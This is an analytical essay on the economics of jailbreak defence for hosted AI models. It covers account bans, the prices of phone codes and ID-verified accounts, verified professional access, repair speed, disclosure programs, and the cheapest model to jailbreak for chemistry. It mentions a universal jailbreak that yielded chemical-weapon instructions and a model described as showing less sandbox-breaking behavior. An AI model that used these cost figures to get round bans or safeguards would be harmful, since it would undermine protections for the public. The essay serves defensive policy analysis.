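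Even good safeguard layers burden a jailbreaker less than extra radar bands burdened a bomber, which had to carry another jammer for each band on every flight. An additional layer makes a jailbreak harder to find, but using it once found may take no more effort than before.

### Flags, bans and the price of an account

Missiles that home on jamming put the attacker's equipment at risk whenever he transmits. A developer can do something similar by closing accounts that raise too many flags. The attacker's bill is then:

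*total = fees + (number of tries ÷ tries per account) × price of an account*

In an invented example, an attack needs 100,000 tries and costs $50 in fees. The developer bans each account after 100 tries, and a new account costs $5. The attacker therefore needs 1,000 accounts, which raises the total cost from $50 to $5,050. Banning accounts after 20 tries would raise it to $25,050.

The price of an account matters most, and part of that price is the verification code that many websites send to a phone number before opening an account. Vendors with banks of SIM cards sell these codes in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A code cost $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. It attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia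 to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID.

Identity checks cost more to get around. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, describes advertisements for Claude accounts registered to people in Indonesia. The accounts cost 350 to 2,400 yuan, depending on the subscription, and the sellers offered no guarantee against a later ban. A viral post described a man riding 1,500 kilometers by motorcycle to pay villagers to take the identity check, but nobody has confirmed that he completed any deals.

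The table applies such prices to the invented attack. The $15 comes from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), which describes an advertisement offering that sum to anyone who would open an email account and register it with a verification service. The advertisement had 15 places and drew 87 applications.

| What the attacker buys | Price each | Bill for 100,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
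| Nothing, because the developer doesn't ban | $0 | $50 |
| A US phone code | $0.26 | $310 |
| The account in the invented example | $5 | $5,050 |
| A person to register an account | $15 | $15,050 |
| The cheapest ID-checked account, at 7 yuan to the dollar | $50 | $50,050 |

If accounts cost only 26 cents each, most of the protection disappears, because the bans add only $260 to the attacker's cost. The actual figure would be somewhat higher, because a paid AI account also needs a means of payment and some verification codes don't work. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked only 21 percent of the time, which would raise the cost from 26 cents to about $1.24. Another vendor's codes worked more than 90 percent of the time.

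Large operations already treat bans as a running expense. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material, or about 670 per account. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. Most of these requests looked harmless individually, so a jailbreaker's accounts would probably not last as long. Anthropic caught the largest campaign, by MiniMax, while it was still running, because tens of thousands of similar requests form a pattern.

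Resellers also weaken bans, because an attacker who goes through one doesn't need his own account, and any flags he triggers are mixed with other customers' traffic. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that developers in China can buy access to Claude for as little as 10 percent of the usual price. In one ordinary Beijing office building, six of the roughly 30 tenants sell such access, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. But a reseller loses its account when the model's developer bans it, so it has a reason to drop customers who cause bans.

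Wrongful bans can cost the developer more than running the system does. If automatically closing 1,000 accounts costs the developer $100 and the attacker spends $5,000 to replace them, the cost-exchange ratio is 50. But if the same rule also bans 50 paying customers worth $200 each, the developer loses another $10,000, and the ratio falls to about 0.5. These figures are invented, but Antipov reports complaints from Chinese and Russian users who lost their accounts after passing the identity check.

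### Verified access for professionals

A fiber-optic drone avoids jamming by not using radio. The AI counterpart is to move risky but legitimate work out of the public service, where anyone can send the same prompts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the latest versions of Fable, which is public, and Mythos, which is the same model with looser safeguards for approved applicants.

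Access has widened quickly. In June about 200 organizations could use Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) then introduced three tiers in October, and individuals can apply for the lowest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the terms:

| Tier | Main use | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
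|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response and malware analysis | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized attacks on an organization's own systems | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorized tests of power grids, flight systems and the like | Organizations | Up to 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

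Verifying users lowers the expected cost of answering ambiguous requests. In the earlier invented example, one in every 1,000 people asking was a criminal, and an answer cost $10 on average while a refusal cost $5. If checks reduced the criminal share to one in 100,000, an answer would cost 10 cents on average, and the developer should give it. The public classifier can then stay strict with less burden on professionals.

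Public users may benefit too as the classifiers improve. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 percent and biology blocks by about 40 percent. A smaller safety margin would also reduce blocks, but Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before.

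Verification reduces the number of intruders but can't shut them all out, as fiber does with jammers. An attacker can steal an approved account, bribe an employee or pose as a security researcher. Anthropic limits the damage with keys that expire. Organizations must replace their software's keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026, even the lowest tier no longer allows long-lived keys. A stolen key therefore soon stops working, as it would in a military GPS receiver. However, Anthropic relies on organizations to attest that they have the required controls.

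The program would have helped Hugging Face in July only if its staff had already joined, because they finished their investigation in hours and even the fastest approval has a target of two days. Verified access also gives AI companies a say in who can defend themselves well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new center of power in the security industry, where access to models now matters alongside talent and data.

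### Checks outside the model

Other checks do not depend on the model. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code needs the DNA, and a company that makes DNA to order can compare the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who is buying. These checks work the same way however the buyer worded his questions to a chatbot, and even if he used an open-weight model with its refusals removed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models similarly do not rely on refusals, because filtering keeps the knowledge out of the parameters.

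DNA screening has the usual weaknesses of a detector. It can miss a disguised sequence or stop a harmless order, and a buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. It also can't stop an attack that needs no DNA.

For cyberattacks, the equivalent is to repair the software that a jailbroken model would help someone break into. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, says in Pogorelec's report that each round of work with Claude has left "fewer, subtler bugs to find" in the Firefox browser. But he also says that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding vulnerabilities, so many bugs evidently remained. As developers fix them, a jailbreak that unlocks bug-finding becomes less valuable, even if it still works.

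### How fast developers repair

Fast repair should be the easiest design to carry over to hosted models, because a developer can update every user's safeguards at once. Faster repair raises a safeguard's average effectiveness. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99 percent of attacks when intact and 50 percent while an unpatched jailbreak is circulating, and a new jailbreak appears every 60 days. On average, it blocks 84 percent of attacks if repairs take 18 days and almost 97 percent if they take three.

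The only repair with well-documented dates, to Fable 5 in June, took 18 days. It is hard to generalize from this case because a government was waiting for the result and Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards in the month before launch. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes for future jailbreaks in its most severe class as soon as it confirms their severity.

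At the other extreme, some reports apparently have no effect. Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, a research training program, told SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI describe this in an August 2026 article, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. FAR.AI tests models for several developers, and Gleave says these developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is and set their own timetable for fixing it.

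Developers and outsiders also disagree about what it takes to fix jailbreaks. Google has said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. If they are right, bug bounties are a good investment, because each paid report could help block many jailbreaks.

AI developers also have less time to benefit from a repair than radar engineers did. The Type 85 radar's defense against the carcinotron was still useful in the 1980s, but OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 within months. The developer can train the next model's safeguards on the old attacks, and probably does. Even so, the UK AI Security Institute needed only hours each to break the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and its successor.

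### Reporting, publishing or withholding a jailbreak

A developer can fix only the jailbreaks it knows about, so a researcher who finds one has to decide whom to tell. Britain faced a related decision about Window, a radar-jamming foil, and delayed using it for more than a year for fear that Germany would copy it.

| Choice | Reason for it | Reason against it | Parallel with Window |
|---|---|---|---|
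| Report privately | The developer can fix it before most attackers learn of it | The developer may ignore it, and its competitors stay exposed | Britain made its own radars less vulnerable during the delay |
| Publish | Users get a warning and the developer comes under pressure | Anyone can copy it until a fix arrives | Using Window over Hamburg showed Germany the method |
| Withhold | The researcher doesn't help attackers | Nobody fixes it, and others may already have it | Germany already had its own foil |

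Britain could keep Window (radar-jamming chaff) secret and still fix its own radars, because it controlled both. An independent researcher who finds a jailbreak can't fix the model. If the researcher stays silent, anyone else who finds the weakness can exploit it, so that silence protects users less than Britain's secrecy protected its radars. A criminal or an intelligence service is closer to Britain's position, because using a jailbreak risks making it useless.

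Private reporting followed by publication after a fixed period avoids most of these problems, and software companies have long accepted it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to join a bounty program and sign a nondisclosure agreement that can last indefinitely. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws.

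Anthropic treats cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 differently. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, publish it at a time coordinated with the company, and tell other developers whose models it affects. The program doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure explains the difference, not the severity of the risk. The kind of harm may also matter, since people can patch a software flaw after a leak but have no similar way to protect themselves from a nerve agent. That would justify keeping the harmful answers secret permanently, but not hiding the fact that a jailbreak existed and took four months to fix.

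### Proposals for a shared disclosure system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to publish their severity criteria, accept reports all year, share attack data with one another, and allow a general description of each jailbreak to be published once it is fixed or a set waiting period has passed. They also want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, notify all affected developers simultaneously, and publish how long each one takes to fix the problem. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done similar work for software since 1988. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had already proposed such a center for AI.

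Researchers from several US universities have released a prototype of one part of the system, FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that can send one report to several organizations. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), argues that coordination is especially hard when one flaw affects several companies' systems. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, the demonstration version sends reports only to a few organizations that have agreed to take them.

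CNAS would give the US government a larger role, with the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, receiving reports, reproducing the attacks, trying them on other companies' models and authorizing publication. This could have settled the dispute over Fable 5 sooner, because the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. But researchers may hesitate to give new jailbreaks to an intelligence agency that could use them.

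China already requires something similar for ordinary software. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), vendors must report flaws to a ministry within two days. Researchers may not publish details before a fix is available, and they may not share those details with any overseas organization except the vendor. Applied to jailbreaks, that last rule would stop a researcher from warning a second foreign company whose model had the same weakness.

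All these systems need a common measure of severity. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4, and each step is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's score depends on how much it lets attackers do beyond what they already can. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, but it scores 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

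Publishing a jailbreak can raise its score because the scale also includes how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. Developers therefore have a consistent reason to ask for a delay, but also an incentive to keep asking, so the clearinghouse would need a deadline that a developer couldn't extend alone.

### Moving to a weaker model

An attacker needs to break only one model that is good enough for his purpose, so his cost is the lowest price among such models. At FAR.AI's July prices for chemistry, the lowest was $102, for Grok 4.5. Better safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would not have changed it. If Grok's developer alone had matched the safeguards of the two best-defended models, the lowest price would have risen only to $307, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Google had matched them too, it would have risen above $14,200.

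This is the main argument for a common minimum standard. Such a standard would help most where the cheapest adequate model is hosted, and the developers with the weakest safeguards would bear most of the cost. Anthropic has promised to work toward a voluntary standard and wants regulation to apply the same rules to all leading developers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a common standard, since it already pays for strict safeguards and loses customers to false refusals, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

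Open-weight models limit what the standard can achieve. If they are less than a year behind the best closed models, a rule for hosted models can limit misuse of a dangerous new ability for only about that long. Large-scale copying of closed models through fraudulent accounts could shorten that lag. Anthropic warns that models trained this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the danger grows if their developers release the weights. For abilities that open-weight models already have, DNA screening and software repairs would help more than the standard.

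The standard could require a result, such as surviving a set number of hours of expert attack or repairing serious jailbreaks within a week, or it could prescribe a particular classifier. Compliance would be easier to check with a prescribed classifier, but every company could end up with the same blind spot. The shared attack data that Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend carries a milder version of this risk, because classifiers trained on the same examples may miss the same attacks. The improvement would probably be worth the risk for the weakest developers, but the strongest would have more reason to keep some of their data and methods different from everyone else's.
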